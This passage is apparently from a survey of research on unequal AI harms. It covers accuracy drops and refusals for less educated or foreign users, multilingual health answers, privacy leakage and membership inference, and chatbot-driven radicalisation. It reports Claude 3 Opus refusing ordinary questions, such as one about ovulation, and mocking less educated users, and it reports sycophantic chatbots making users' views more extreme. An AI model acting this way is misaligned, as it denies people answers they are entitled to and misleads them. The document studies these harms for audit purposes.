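The researchers put a short biography of an invented user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions, 817 from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. In the control condition, the models received only the question. The main users were a neuroscientist from Boston, an astrophysicist from Mumbai who writes imperfect English, a Texan called Jimmy who "didn't get much schoolin'", and Alexei, a man from a Russian village who also had little schooling.

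On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for the less educated users and for the non-native speakers than in the control condition. Alexei, a less educated non-native speaker, generally got the worst answers. On SciQ, Claude's accuracy dropped most clearly, while GPT-4's drops for the less educated users were small enough to be due to chance.

Jimmy and the neuroscientist differ in far more than schooling, including their hobbies and grammar. A second experiment therefore used pairs of biographies that differed in education but had the same hobbies and nearly the same wording. The table gives the percentage of SciQ questions that each model answered correctly.

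| Model | No biography | American, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, more educated | Iranian, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Claude scored 2.4 points lower for the less educated American user than for the educated one, but 25.5 points lower for the less educated Iranian than for the educated one. An audit that varied only education among Americans, or only nationality among graduates, would have missed nearly all of this gap. GPT-4's scores were similar for all the users. Llama's results are harder to interpret as bias, because its scores were almost as low for the educated American as for the less educated Iranian. Compared with no biography, all four biographies lowered this small model's science scores but raised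 its TruthfulQA scores. The effect also depends on the biography, because in another experiment Llama did slightly better on science with biographies of highly educated users than with none.

The researchers also compared the models' accuracy for users from different countries, using biographies based on those of real doctoral students. Claude answered about 92 per cent of SciQ questions correctly for the Iranian students and 95 per cent for the American ones. Its TruthfulQA scores were higher for the Chinese students than in the control condition. GPT-4 and Llama showed essentially no difference by country. For users with little education, Claude's SciQ accuracy was about 92 per cent for Americans, 84 per cent for Chinese users and 80 per cent for Iranians.

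### Refusals and mockery

These accuracy figures count a refusal as a failure, so a low score can reflect false answers, refusals or both. Claude refused 10.9 per cent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61 per cent in the control condition and 3.01 per cent for less educated Americans. GPT-4 refused 0.03 per cent of questions from the same foreign users, and Llama refused 1.83 per cent.

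Claude refused to answer some questions about nuclear power, anatomy, drugs, Judaism and the 9/11 attacks when the user was less educated and from Iran or Russia, but answered them for other users. One of these questions was when ovulation usually occurs in the menstrual cycle. A refusal is not misinformation, but someone trying to avoid a pregnancy needs the answer and may look for it in a less reliable source.

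Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74 per cent of those given to less educated users and under 1 per cent of those given to highly educated users. One reply begins, "I tink da monkey gonna learn ta interact wit da humans".

Claude may have given some of the wrong answers because it took the biography as a role to play. The biography is in the first person and comes straight before the question, and in one reply Claude writes "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters", as if it were the villager. If so, some of the wrong answers show how Claude imitates an uneducated man rather than what it tells one. In other replies Claude is clearly addressing the user, as when it calls a question outside "the scope of your life experiences in your small village". The user gets a poor answer in both cases.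 A developer could prevent the role confusion by marking clearly which text describes the user, but that would not reduce the condescension.

Some of the mocking replies that the researchers print also contain the right answer, such as one in broken English that correctly names a bar graph. The count of refusals may therefore include some correct answers that were phrased mockingly.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest two causes but test neither. The training text may contain a common prejudice that non-native speakers are less intelligent. Post-training may add to this, because raters who don't know a subject tend to reward answers that match what they already believe, and a model can learn from this to give people like them less accurate answers.

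Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot as Alexei does, and the researchers acknowledge that their biographies are caricatures. They worry more about chatbots that remember facts about users between conversations. A stored note that a user left school at 15 would be less exaggerated than Alexei's introduction, and the experiment does not show how much effect it would have. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) comes closer to ordinary use by placing an earlier conversation with a male or female user before the same medical question.

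### Later audits

Audits with newer models have mostly found smaller or less consistent differences. Across the 18 identities that Zhang and colleagues tested, TruthfulQA accuracy differed from the average by a mean of 0.9 points for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-8B and 1.5 points for gpt-oss-20B. Accuracy varied more with education than with religion, race, career, age or gender, which fits the earlier study. But the study described each identity in one short line, a much weaker cue than Alexei's biography, so the smaller differences don't prove that models have improved.

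In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested the effect of what users state about themselves separately from the effect of how they write. They asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B to complete 2,219 sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. When the user stated that he was Black, the models refused more often, and their answers were less like the original text. When the request was in African American English and didn't mention race, the models almost never refused, and their answers were slightly closer to the original text than their answers to requests in standard English. The answers to African American English requests were also more negative in tone, especially on politics and religion.

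The dialect appeared only in the instruction, which the researchers had drafted with a language model's help, and closeness to Wikipedia's wording is a rough measure of accuracy. The result still matters for anyone who wants to repeat the test on Alexei because the kind of cue can change the conclusion, as Weeber and colleagues also found.

In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B for career advice on behalf of eight kinds of user, who differed in age, gender and whether they were born in the United States. They made 30 requests for each kind of user, and both models answered every one, but the tone varied. GPT-4 used 0.73 cautious expressions such as "might" per 100 words for young American-born men and 0.40 for older American-born women.

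This is weak evidence of a real difference. The audit compared every pair of identities on four measures for each of the two models. That makes 224 comparisons, of which about 11 would look significant by chance. The researchers did not correct for this, and they call the results exploratory. Models also rarely refuse to give anyone career advice, whereas Claude withheld answers to questions about nuclear power and anatomy. The audit ran in December 2025 and January 2026 but used a version of GPT-4 from January 2024.

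None of these audits covers a leading model of 2026. Claude 3 Opus's 10.9 per cent refusal rate is not a reliable guide to how current Claude models behave, and the clean result on career advice doesn't show that the problem has gone.

### Health answers in other languages

Evidence about languages is more recent. *HealMed* (2026) presents a medical test of 1,000 items in nine languages, built with the help of 23 physicians and other medical experts, with two experts checking every translation. On multiple-choice and inference questions, the five proprietary models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, were between 1.9 and 5.5 percentage points less accurate in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in six languages with plentiful digital text, such as English and Chinese. The gap was 26.8 points for Qwen2.5-72B and between 13.6 and 20.8 points for three models with special medical training.

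Models scored about as well in Thai as in Japanese and Chinese. Most of the loss was in Swahili and Zulu, where the 14 models averaged 15.4 and 28.9 points below their English scores. Explicit refusals were rare. GPT-4o declined 2 per cent of open-ended questions in Zulu and none in English, while the newer GPT-5.4 declined none in either language.

*HealMed* also shows that a test can easily mismeasure a small gap. Correcting the machine translations raised or lowered accuracy in Zulu by an average of 5.8 points, more than the gap for any of the proprietary models. This makes it harder to interpret *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), in which GPT-5 scored 73.4 per cent in English and 45.4 per cent in Zulu. GPT-5.4 may be much better in Zulu than GPT-5, or the two tests may differ in their questions and translations.

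People in poorer places may not be using the best models. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) compared a leading online model with five small models that can run offline on an ordinary computer. The models were asked 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in English and in Hausa, a language with tens of millions of speakers in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. In one question, a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months asks whether he can stop his six-month treatment. Two Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigerian guidelines, from 2 for a correct answer to −1 for a harmful one.

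The small models' average fell from 1.57 in English to −0.03 in Hausa, while the leading model's fell only from 2.00 to 1.75. One small model timed out on most Hausa questions, and another often replied in Swahili, which is unrelated to Hausa. Some models also gave wrong advice in fluent, confident language. This is more dangerous than a reply in the wrong language, which a reader will probably ignore if she can't understand it.

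The study has only 128 answers, and the raters disagreed about whether an unintelligible reply to an emergency counts as harmful. Depending on how the researchers resolved this disagreement, 25 or 38 per cent of the small models' Hausa answers were harmful. The gap between the small models and the leading one is large either way, which suggests that a Hausa speaker's risk depends heavily on which model she can afford to run. An audit of leading models alone would miss this difference in risk.

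Similar average scores in two languages can also hide differences on individual questions. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested four models on 433 engineering questions in Persian and in English. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.2 points higher in Persian, and Grok 4 scored 2.5 points higher in English. But the models answered many questions correctly in only one language, and this happened about equally often for each language. Persian speakers as a group are hardly worse off, but a student who asks in Persian may still get a wrong answer to a question that the model would have answered correctly in English.

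Someone who switches to English may also get weaker answers if they write it less fluently. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) tested 34 open models on 5,000 English requests, which a model had translated from real Chinese requests at different levels of fluency. The models did not copy spelling mistakes into their answers, but vague or badly organised requests got weaker answers. A one-point improvement on a four-point scale of, for example, vocabulary raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five.

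These effects are small, and because the tasks were writing and editing, the study measures the overall quality of the answers rather than their truth. Some of the loss in quality may come from requests whose meaning changed in translation. However, the study conveyed fluency through the request itself rather than a biography of the user, so the disadvantage it shows can arise without any assumption about who the user is.

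### News and elections

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a 14-language comparison organised by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, concludes that AI assistants misrepresent news whatever the language. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of them and major problems with accuracy in 20 per cent. The tools are improving. When the BBC repeated its own earlier test, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 to 37 per cent, according to the EBU and the BBC.

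These totals don't show whether some audiences get more errors than others. A fair comparison would require journalists in every country to judge answers to equally difficult questions by the same standard.

Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, controlled the material more tightly by giving GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash short passages about parties' positions in the 2025 German and Dutch elections and asking where each party stood. In the German tests, the models scored about 97 per cent for faithful, impartial and suitably cautious answers when the passage was clear. The score fell to 86 per cent when the researchers removed the relevant passage, 85 per cent when they made it vague and 80 per cent when they added a contradictory one.

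The failures varied with the party's name and the language of the answer. To test language, the researchers kept the evidence in its original language and asked for the answer in English. This is roughly the situation of a new citizen who is more comfortable in English than in German, and who is also less able to check the answer against the party's own words.

Withholding an answer can protect people if the answer would probably be wrong. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) reports that during the 2024 elections, Microsoft's moderation of election questions in Copilot worked significantly better in English than in German or Dutch. If a chatbot often gets election dates wrong, a German speaker who receives an answer may be worse off than an English speaker who is refused one and has to look elsewhere. Claude could answer the ovulation question correctly, so in that case the person who is refused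 may be worse off. An audit that treats all refusals as harmful, or all as safe, will misjudge one of these cases.

### A test for increased vulnerability

All these studies measure what models write. To show that a system has made one group more vulnerable than another, researchers would have to measure how much it changes people in each group. Suppose they recruit tenants from groups A and B, give a random half of each group the housing chatbot, and later ask everyone about false claims such as the need for a paid agent. The tenants without the chatbot show what would have happened anyway, for instance because a newspaper corrected the rumour that month. The measure is then

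(A with chatbot − A without) − (B with chatbot − B without)

Suppose that belief in the false claims falls from 30 to 28 per cent in group A and from 20 to 10 per cent in group B:

(28 − 30) − (10 − 20) = −2 + 10 = 8 points

The gap between the groups grows from 10 points to 18, although nobody is worse off and both groups believe fewer falsehoods than before.

This fits allocational or quality-of-service harm better than vulnerability harm. The chatbot has made group A slightly less open to deception, and withdrawing it would leave both groups believing more false claims. Group A's complaint is that it received an unfair share of a benefit, since the office provided a service that works five times as well for other people.

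The wider gap can still lead to new harm if somebody exploits it. If the groups are the same size, A's members make up 60 per cent of the believers without the chatbot and 74 per cent with it. A fraudster who poses as a paid agent can now find victims more efficiently by advertising only to group A. If he moves all his effort there, more of its members may lose money than before, even though fewer of them believe the claim. Researchers would have to check fraud reports for this, because the belief survey would show only the improvement.

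A study should report the change in each group as well as the difference between the changes. Suppose a chatbot raises belief in a false claim from 30 to 34 per cent in group A and lowers it from 20 to 16 per cent in group B. The changes differ by 8 points, and the chatbot has misled people in group A who would not otherwise have believed the claim. This is a much stronger case of vulnerability harm than the same 8-point difference would be if belief had not risen in group A.

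Whether the gap shrinks or grows can also depend on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. If belief in the claims falls from 30 to 24 per cent in group A and from 20 to 15 per cent in group B, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 9, but the ratio rises from 1.5 to 1.6. Researchers should choose the measure before they see the results.

### Why the test needs so many people

Detecting a difference between two changes takes about four times as many people as detecting a single change of the same size. Suppose *N* people take part, half of them with the chatbot, and *σ*² is the variance of their answers, a measure of how much individuals differ. The average effect of the chatbot is the difference between two averages of *N*/2 people each, and the variance of that estimate is

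*σ*² / (*N*/2) + *σ*² / (*N*/2) = 4*σ*² / *N*

The comparison between groups A and B uses four averages, each from only *N*/4 people, and the uncertainty in all four adds up:

4 × *σ*² / (*N*/4) = 16*σ*² / *N*

The estimated difference between two equal-sized groups has four times the variance of the estimated average effect. Variance shrinks in proportion to the number of people, so if a study needs *N* people to estimate the average effect, it needs 4*N* to estimate the difference equally precisely. If the difference is only half as large as the average effect, the estimate must also be twice as precise, which again takes four times as many people, or 16*N* in total.

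If it takes 3,200 people to detect an average effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, it takes about 12,800 to detect a difference in effect of the same size between two equally large groups, and about 51,200 to detect a difference half that size. If one group makes up only a tenth of the sample, detecting the larger difference takes about 11 times as many people as detecting the average effect, rather than four times as many, so researchers who want to study a minority should recruit extra members of it.

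*Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment with chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories, shows how hard it is to detect differences between groups. Among its 903 participants, a conversation lowered belief by an estimated 8.3 points in people who had given less thought than most to whether they might be wrong, and by 12.3 points in those who had given it more. Both effects are clearly above zero, but the 4-point difference between them is not, because its plausible range runs from about −1 to 9. The study compared habits of mind, not social groups, but a difference between social groups would be just as hard to detect. A finding of "no significant difference between groups" is therefore weak reassurance unless the study was very large.

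### When the help stops

A chatbot can help people judge news more accurately while they use it but leave them no better, or even worse, at judging news on their own. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people in the United States and Britain over four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news pictures with headlines were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, and judged them again. They then judged new items alone.

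Participants' accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points with the chatbot's help. But when they judged new items alone afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Nearly all of the decline was on fake items, so participants increasingly mistook fake news for real news.

People's accuracy at the start of each session, before they had used the chatbot that day, is a better measure of lasting skill. It was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, a drop that could be due to chance. The participants evidently learned little in a month, but the study doesn't establish that the chatbot did lasting damage to their judgement. The steeper decline straight after the conversations could be due to reliance on the chatbot or to tiredness. Everyone in the study used the chatbot, so there was no comparison group doing the same task for four weeks without it.

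The chatbot was also unusually trustworthy, because Rani and colleagues had tested it on 55 items beforehand and removed the six it got wrong. When participants started with a wrong answer, they changed it after 81 per cent of the conversations. If people defer as readily to a chatbot that is mistaken, they will adopt its errors, and speakers of the languages it handles badly will adopt more of them.

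Relying on a chatbot can make a group more vulnerable even when every answer is correct. Suppose tenants in groups A and B both learn to check rumours with the housing chatbot, and the office then drops the Somali version to save money. Somali speakers lose the help and have had less practice at judging rumours themselves. Many young people are already exposed to this kind of risk. About one in five American teenagers regularly gets news from chatbots, according to the Pew Research Center figures that Conner-Simons cites in *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*.

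How the chatbot helps may matter. In Rani and colleagues' exploratory analysis, participants whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fakes before they used it in a session, while those whose chatbot gave away the answer at the start tended to be worse. Questions may teach people to judge for themselves, but it is equally possible that people who are already good at the task give a chatbot more to ask about. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that assigns the two styles at random.

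## Unequal exposure of personal data

Sheng and colleagues also count the exposure of personal data as a vulnerability harm. Like misinformation, this exposure is a form of bias only if some groups lose more privacy than others or suffer more from the same loss.

### How personal data gets out

A model can memorise part of its training text and later repeat it. Sheng and colleagues base their claim on *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), in which Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered hundreds of training passages from GPT-2. The passages included names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some appeared in only one training document. Like most extraction studies, this one did not compare social groups, so it showed a privacy risk but not that the risk was unequal.

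Researchers disagree about how much personal data current models have memorised. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) found birthdays, email addresses and home addresses especially likely to leak. But *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) re-examined such leaks in 32 languages and concluded that clues in the prompt explain most of them. For example, a model given a name and an employer may guess a work email address from the usual pattern. Deleting that person's records from the training data would not prevent the guess.

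Models can also infer private traits from ordinary text. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), the first guess was right for 76.5 per cent of 2,166 inferred details.

People confide in chatbots, and companies store what they write. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected ChatGPT histories from volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. About 34.5 per cent of the 1.24 million messages contained personal information, most often about work, education, habits or mood. In *Position*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) report that public links exposed more than 370,000 conversations with the chatbot Grok. They also reviewed 1,322 papers on privacy and found that 92 per cent dealt with memorised training data or with cryptographic protection for chats.

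Mireshghallah and Li argue that people who can't afford a subscription give up their data instead. Their account of company policies in autumn 2025 only partly supports this. Google did not train on paying customers' prompts, but OpenAI and Anthropic by default trained on individuals' chats whether they paid or not. The clearest divide was between organisations with business contracts and individual users.

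### Why groups can differ

Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) gives one reason why a model may memorise rare examples. Most data has a "long tail" of rare cases. A model can learn a common pattern from thousands of similar examples, so no single one matters much. A rare example has few others like it, so the model may be able to get it right only by memorising it. Feldman defines an example's label as memorised if the model gives that label after training on the example but probably would not have done so otherwise.

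Suppose the housing office trains its chatbot on 10,000 old letters, 12 of them from Somali tenants. The chatbot may memorise more of each of those 12 letters than of a typical letter. But belonging to a small group doesn't make everything a person writes unusual. A Somali tenant's complaint about a broken boiler may read like a hundred others, while an English tenant's letter about an escaped pet python is probably unique.

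The same leak can also harm some people much more than others. If the chatbot's logs leak, a citizen who asked about late rent may be embarrassed, but a tenant who mentioned an expired visa could face deportation. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) similarly note in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* that revealing that a patient has HIV matters far more than revealing a low white blood cell count. One group can therefore suffer more harm than another even if both groups' data leaks at the same rate.

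### Measuring leakage

Researchers usually measure leakage with a membership test, which they use to infer whether a particular record was in the training data. Membership can itself be private information. If a clinic trained a model only on the notes of HIV patients, anyone who learns that a person's notes were used also learns that person's diagnosis.

Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu (2021), in *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models*, define leakage as

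true-positive rate − false-positive rate

The true-positive rate is the share of training records that the test correctly flags. The false-positive rate is the share of other records that it flags by mistake. Subtracting the second is necessary because a test that flagged every record would catch all the training records without having learned anything. Here is the calculation for two invented groups of tenants:

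| Group | Training records flagged | Other records flagged | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 477 of 900 (53%) | 450 of 900 (50%) | 3 points |
| B | 70 of 100 (70%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 30 points |
| Everyone | 547 of 1,000 (54.7%) | 490 of 1,000 (49%) | 5.7 points |

An auditor who reported only the total would find modest leakage of 5.7 points, even though leakage is ten times as high for group B as for group A.

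Even a separate leakage figure for each group can hide a few people whose data is badly exposed. A test that flags 509 of 1,000 training records and 500 of 1,000 other records has a leakage of 0.9 points, but each flag is hardly more reliable than a coin toss. A test that flags ten of those training records and one of the other records has the same leakage, but ten of its 11 flags are correct. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) therefore recommends reporting how many training records a test can identify with almost no false positives.

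Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, found that models that read chest X-rays expose a minority of patients more than others. For one model, a membership test, which tries to tell whether data was used in training, had an overall AUC of 0.698, where 0.5 is chance. For 2.9 per cent of patients, the AUC for their most exposed X-ray was at least 0.9. When the researchers assigned membership at random as a check, the AUC was below about 0.61 for 99 per cent of patients.

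The measured gap in exposure between groups also depends on how the test's cut-off is set. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, measured the gap between the most and least exposed groups in a set of handwritten digits, treating each digit as a group. The gap was 2.5 points with one cut-off for all records, 1.2 points with one for each group, and 4.9 points with one for each record.

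### Do rare records leak more?

Jagannatha and colleagues trained three kinds of language model on hospital notes and found leakage of up to 7 per cent, with the highest leakage from GPT-2. They then sorted patients by how rare their combination of diagnoses was. In most of the models trained on the notes for more than one pass, data from patients with rarer combinations tended to leak more.

Rarity may not be the whole explanation. The researchers calculated it by multiplying the probabilities of a patient's diagnoses as if they were independent, so someone with ten common illnesses can count as rarer than someone with one unusual disease. People with many illnesses probably also have more notes, and the membership test worked better when it averaged over more of a patient's text.

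*Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when people ask a developer to remove their data. Retraining a large model without the data is expensive, so developers may try "unlearning", which adjusts the existing model to behave as if it had never been trained on the data. Wei and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Llama-2 7B on data that included emails from the American energy company Enron, then tried to make the models unlearn 1 per cent of the training set.

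In one version of the experiment, they chose the emails at random. In another, they took the same emails and changed the area code of each phone number to 484, which appears only once in the collection, while Houston's code, 713, appears 135,307 times. In a third, they used real emails with the rarest codes. The scores below compare a membership test's AUC on each model with its AUC on a model retrained without the emails. Zero means the test can't distinguish the two models, and a score further from zero in either direction means more leakage.

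| Model and unlearning method | Random emails | Code changed to 484 | Real rare codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, none | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.340 |
| GPT-2, SCRUB | 0.167 | 0.251 | 0.321 |
| GPT-2, Langevin | 0.093 | 0.144 | 0.157 |
| Llama-2, none | 0.060 | 0.242 | 0.172 |
| Llama-2, SCRUB | 0.059 | 0.162 | 0.170 |
| Llama-2, gradient ascent | −0.562 | −0.430 | −0.464 |

Across the methods, tests and datasets, leakage was at least 20 per cent higher for rare data in most cases. The exception was gradient ascent on Llama-2, which pushed the model so hard away from the emails that the resulting damage exposed them, and the random emails were exposed most. Langevin unlearning, which adds random noise during training, offered the best balance between privacy and usefulness.

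Wei and colleagues call the rare data "minorities", but having a Pennsylvania phone number in a Texan company's emails does not make someone a member of a disadvantaged social group. The test with changed area codes is also slightly artificial because, in the GPT-2 version, about 100 emails shared the code 484, and the model could have learned it from all of them together. The study gives good evidence that random checks of unlearning can miss badly exposed records, but it doesn't show that Black or Somali people's data leaks more.

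Languages correspond more closely to social groups, but the evidence about them is mixed. *Shared Path* (2025) found that, across 95 languages, models tended to memorise more in those with less training text, once the analysis accounted for similarities between languages. *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) found English among the most exposed languages in its membership tests. The differences were small, and the test was right 50 per cent of the time for French and 51 to 54 per cent for Spanish and Italian.

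Askari and Golnari tested the link to demographic traits more directly. Differences in how clearly the image data revealed a patient's age, sex or race explained almost none of the variation in leakage, but unusual patients' data leaked more. Removing most of the demographic information from the data did not change leakage, although it reduced age gaps in missed diagnoses. These results support rarity more than group membership as an explanation for leakage. A group's data will still leak more if its members' records are unusual, so an auditor has to check for this in each dataset.

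### Who is easiest to infer

Inference can instead expose typical people most. Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which users stated facts such as their age or gender, then had Llama 3.3 70B guess the age, gender and country of 1,057 people from the remaining messages. The model correctly identified 89 per cent of men but 50 per cent of women, 95 per cent of Indians but 53 per cent of Pakistanis, and none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. It often associated technical questions with young men and fluent English with Americans.

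Zaman and Garimella conclude that the model exposes people who fit its stereotypes and misclassifies others. The gender figures don't establish that men are more exposed, because a model that called everyone a man would identify every man. Subtracting the false positive rate corrects for this. The model correctly identified 89 per cent of men but also labelled 46 per cent of women as men, so its score for men is 43 points. Its score for women is almost the same, because there are only two possible answers and misclassifying a person of either sex lowers both scores.

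The gap remains for country. The model also labelled about 10 per cent of people from the other three countries as Indian, which leaves a score of 85 points for Indians. It almost never labelled anyone else as Pakistani, so the score for Pakistanis stays at about 53. The Indian users were therefore easier to identify, and a system was more likely to treat the Pakistani users as somebody else.

Overall accuracy can hide differences between groups. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), Claude guessed people's race from their posts with 79 per cent accuracy. But 79 per cent of the panel was White, so always answering "White" would have done about as well. Claude correctly identified 96 per cent of the White people and did little better than chance for everyone else.

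### The uneven cost of protection

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence a model, usually by capping the change each example can make during training and adding random noise. Rare examples tend to produce the largest changes because the model has learned little from others like them. The cap therefore removes more of their contribution, and the noise more easily obscures what remains.

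Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) showed this with handwritten digits in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*. They cut the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500. An ordinary model still recognised 97 per cent of 8s and 99 per cent of 2s. With the cap alone, accuracy on 8s fell to 93 per cent. With both the cap and the noise, it fell to 77 per cent, while accuracy on 2s was 98 per cent.

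The researchers also trained a model to judge whether tweets were positive or negative, using 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African American English. Privacy protection reduced accuracy much more for the African American English tweets. To speed up training, the researchers had added an emoji that hinted at the answer to about 90 per cent of the tweets, so the size of the loss is a poor guide to real use. But *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) cites later work that found unequal losses in two other text datasets.

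Without protection, the housing office's chatbot may memorise the 12 Somali letters, but adding protection may make it understand Somali tenants less well and give them worse advice about their rent. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) offers a partial remedy by limiting how far the cap can shrink, which improved accuracy for the worst-served class.

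Protection does not always reduce average performance by much. Jagannatha and colleagues reduced leakage to below 1 per cent in most of their protected models, and some of these still predicted clinical text better than a model with no clinical training. Protection can also make leakage more equal. In Yang and colleagues' strictest test, it narrowed the gap between digits from 4.9 to 3.5 points, although the gap appeared to grow slightly in the weaker tests.

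Privacy training does not reliably remove stereotypes either. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) found less bias when models scored ready-made sentences, but no consistent improvement when they generated text. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) reports that some methods meant to make models fairer can weaken privacy by leading a model to memorise more about particular subgroups. Differential privacy in training does not prevent chats from leaking from a company's servers or stop a model from inferring a trait from a new message.

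### From a shared chat to a lost interview

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to improve her job application and mentions that she is pregnant. She sends the chat to a friend through a public link, and a search engine lists the page. An employer's recruitment software looks up her name, finds the chat and adds it to her file. The screening model then lowers her score, and she doesn't get an interview.

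Evidence supports several of these links. Zaman and Garimella found that people often tell chatbots about their work and sometimes about their health, and the Grok case shows that public URLs can expose chats on a large scale. The last link also has some support, because one of the audits of ChatGPT 3.5 found that it discriminated against pregnant candidates when screening résumés. That audit tested a model, so it doesn't show that a real applicant lost an interview.

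None of this evidence covers the middle step, in which an employer finds the chat and uses it. To document that step, an investigator would need the recruitment software's record of which pages it opened for each applicant and the scores it gave before and after reading them. Even if the software opened such pages for everyone, and a man's and a woman's chats were equally exposed, only the woman would risk losing the interview because of a pregnancy.

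Personal data can affect a job application even if none of it leaks. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), models correctly inferred the applicant's demographic group from 75.7 per cent of résumés without names. When the clues were faintest, the rate ranged from 9 to 69 per cent across models. Only a paired audit of those clues could show whether models also mark candidates down for their group.

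## Radicalisation and manipulation

Sheng and colleagues list radicalising views, along with leaked data and misinformation, among the kinds of generated text that can make a group vulnerable. Radicalisation is the process by which someone comes to support or use violence for a cause. People often confuse the claim that a language model can write extremist text for a propagandist with the claim that conversation with a model can move an ordinary user towards extremism.

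Only the claim that conversation with a system can radicalise people fits the idea of vulnerability harm, because the system would then be changing its own users, and it may change some groups more than others. A propagandist who generates leaflets already holds his views, and the model saves him work. His readers would face much the same danger from a leaflet he wrote himself.

### Writing for a propagandist

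Early research focused on how propagandists could use language models. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 for a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute. In 2019 the centre had needed 10 to 12 hours of extra training to make GPT-2 imitate extremist manifestos, and everything the model then wrote sounded like a manifesto. GPT-3 needed only a short sample of text to imitate propaganda, forum discussions or a conspiracy theorist's answers. Without such a sample, it answered questions about the same movements neutrally and mostly accurately. McGuffie and Newhouse warned of large-scale online radicalisation, but they based this warning on how closely the text resembled real extremist writing and did not test its effect on readers.

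Current models differ in what they will write. For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) instructed four leading models to argue for conspiracy theories. GPT-5.2 did so in only 21 per cent of conversations and usually argued against the theory instead. Gemini 3 Pro complied in 88 per cent, Grok 4 in 94 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 in 97 per cent. *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the organisation Tech Against Terrorism could still get dangerous answers from AI models.

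Help with planning an attack is a different problem from radicalisation, because a person who asks for practical help has probably already formed the intention. Tech Against Terrorism has counted more than 30 publicly known cases in which people used AI to prepare or carry out violence, and it links them to more than 70 deaths, according to the Czech report *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých* (Novinky.cz). *"Tell me how to make a bomb"*, from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, discusses a Montreal teenager whom police suspect of planning a school attack with the help of AI, though we can't tell from the allegation where he got his ideology.

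### From a grievance to a target

Suppose a man who has waited six years for a council flat complains to the housing chatbot that newcomers get everything. The chatbot agrees and adds reasons he hadn't thought of. He comes back every evening, partly for the company, and reads the same view in new words. Eventually the chatbot portrays Somali tenants as the people who took his flat, which gives his anger a target. People worry that conversations like these can lead to extremism. They put people like him at risk, if the chatbot persuades them more easily than others, as well as the Somali tenants he may turn against.

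The effect of agreement has the best experimental support. Researchers call it sycophancy when a chatbot agrees with users without good reason. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with agreeing chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeing chatbots had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeing chatbots and considered them unbiased. One-sided facts caused the shift in attitudes, whereas validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Making the housing chatbot less flattering might therefore do little to prevent such shifts if its choice of facts remained one-sided.

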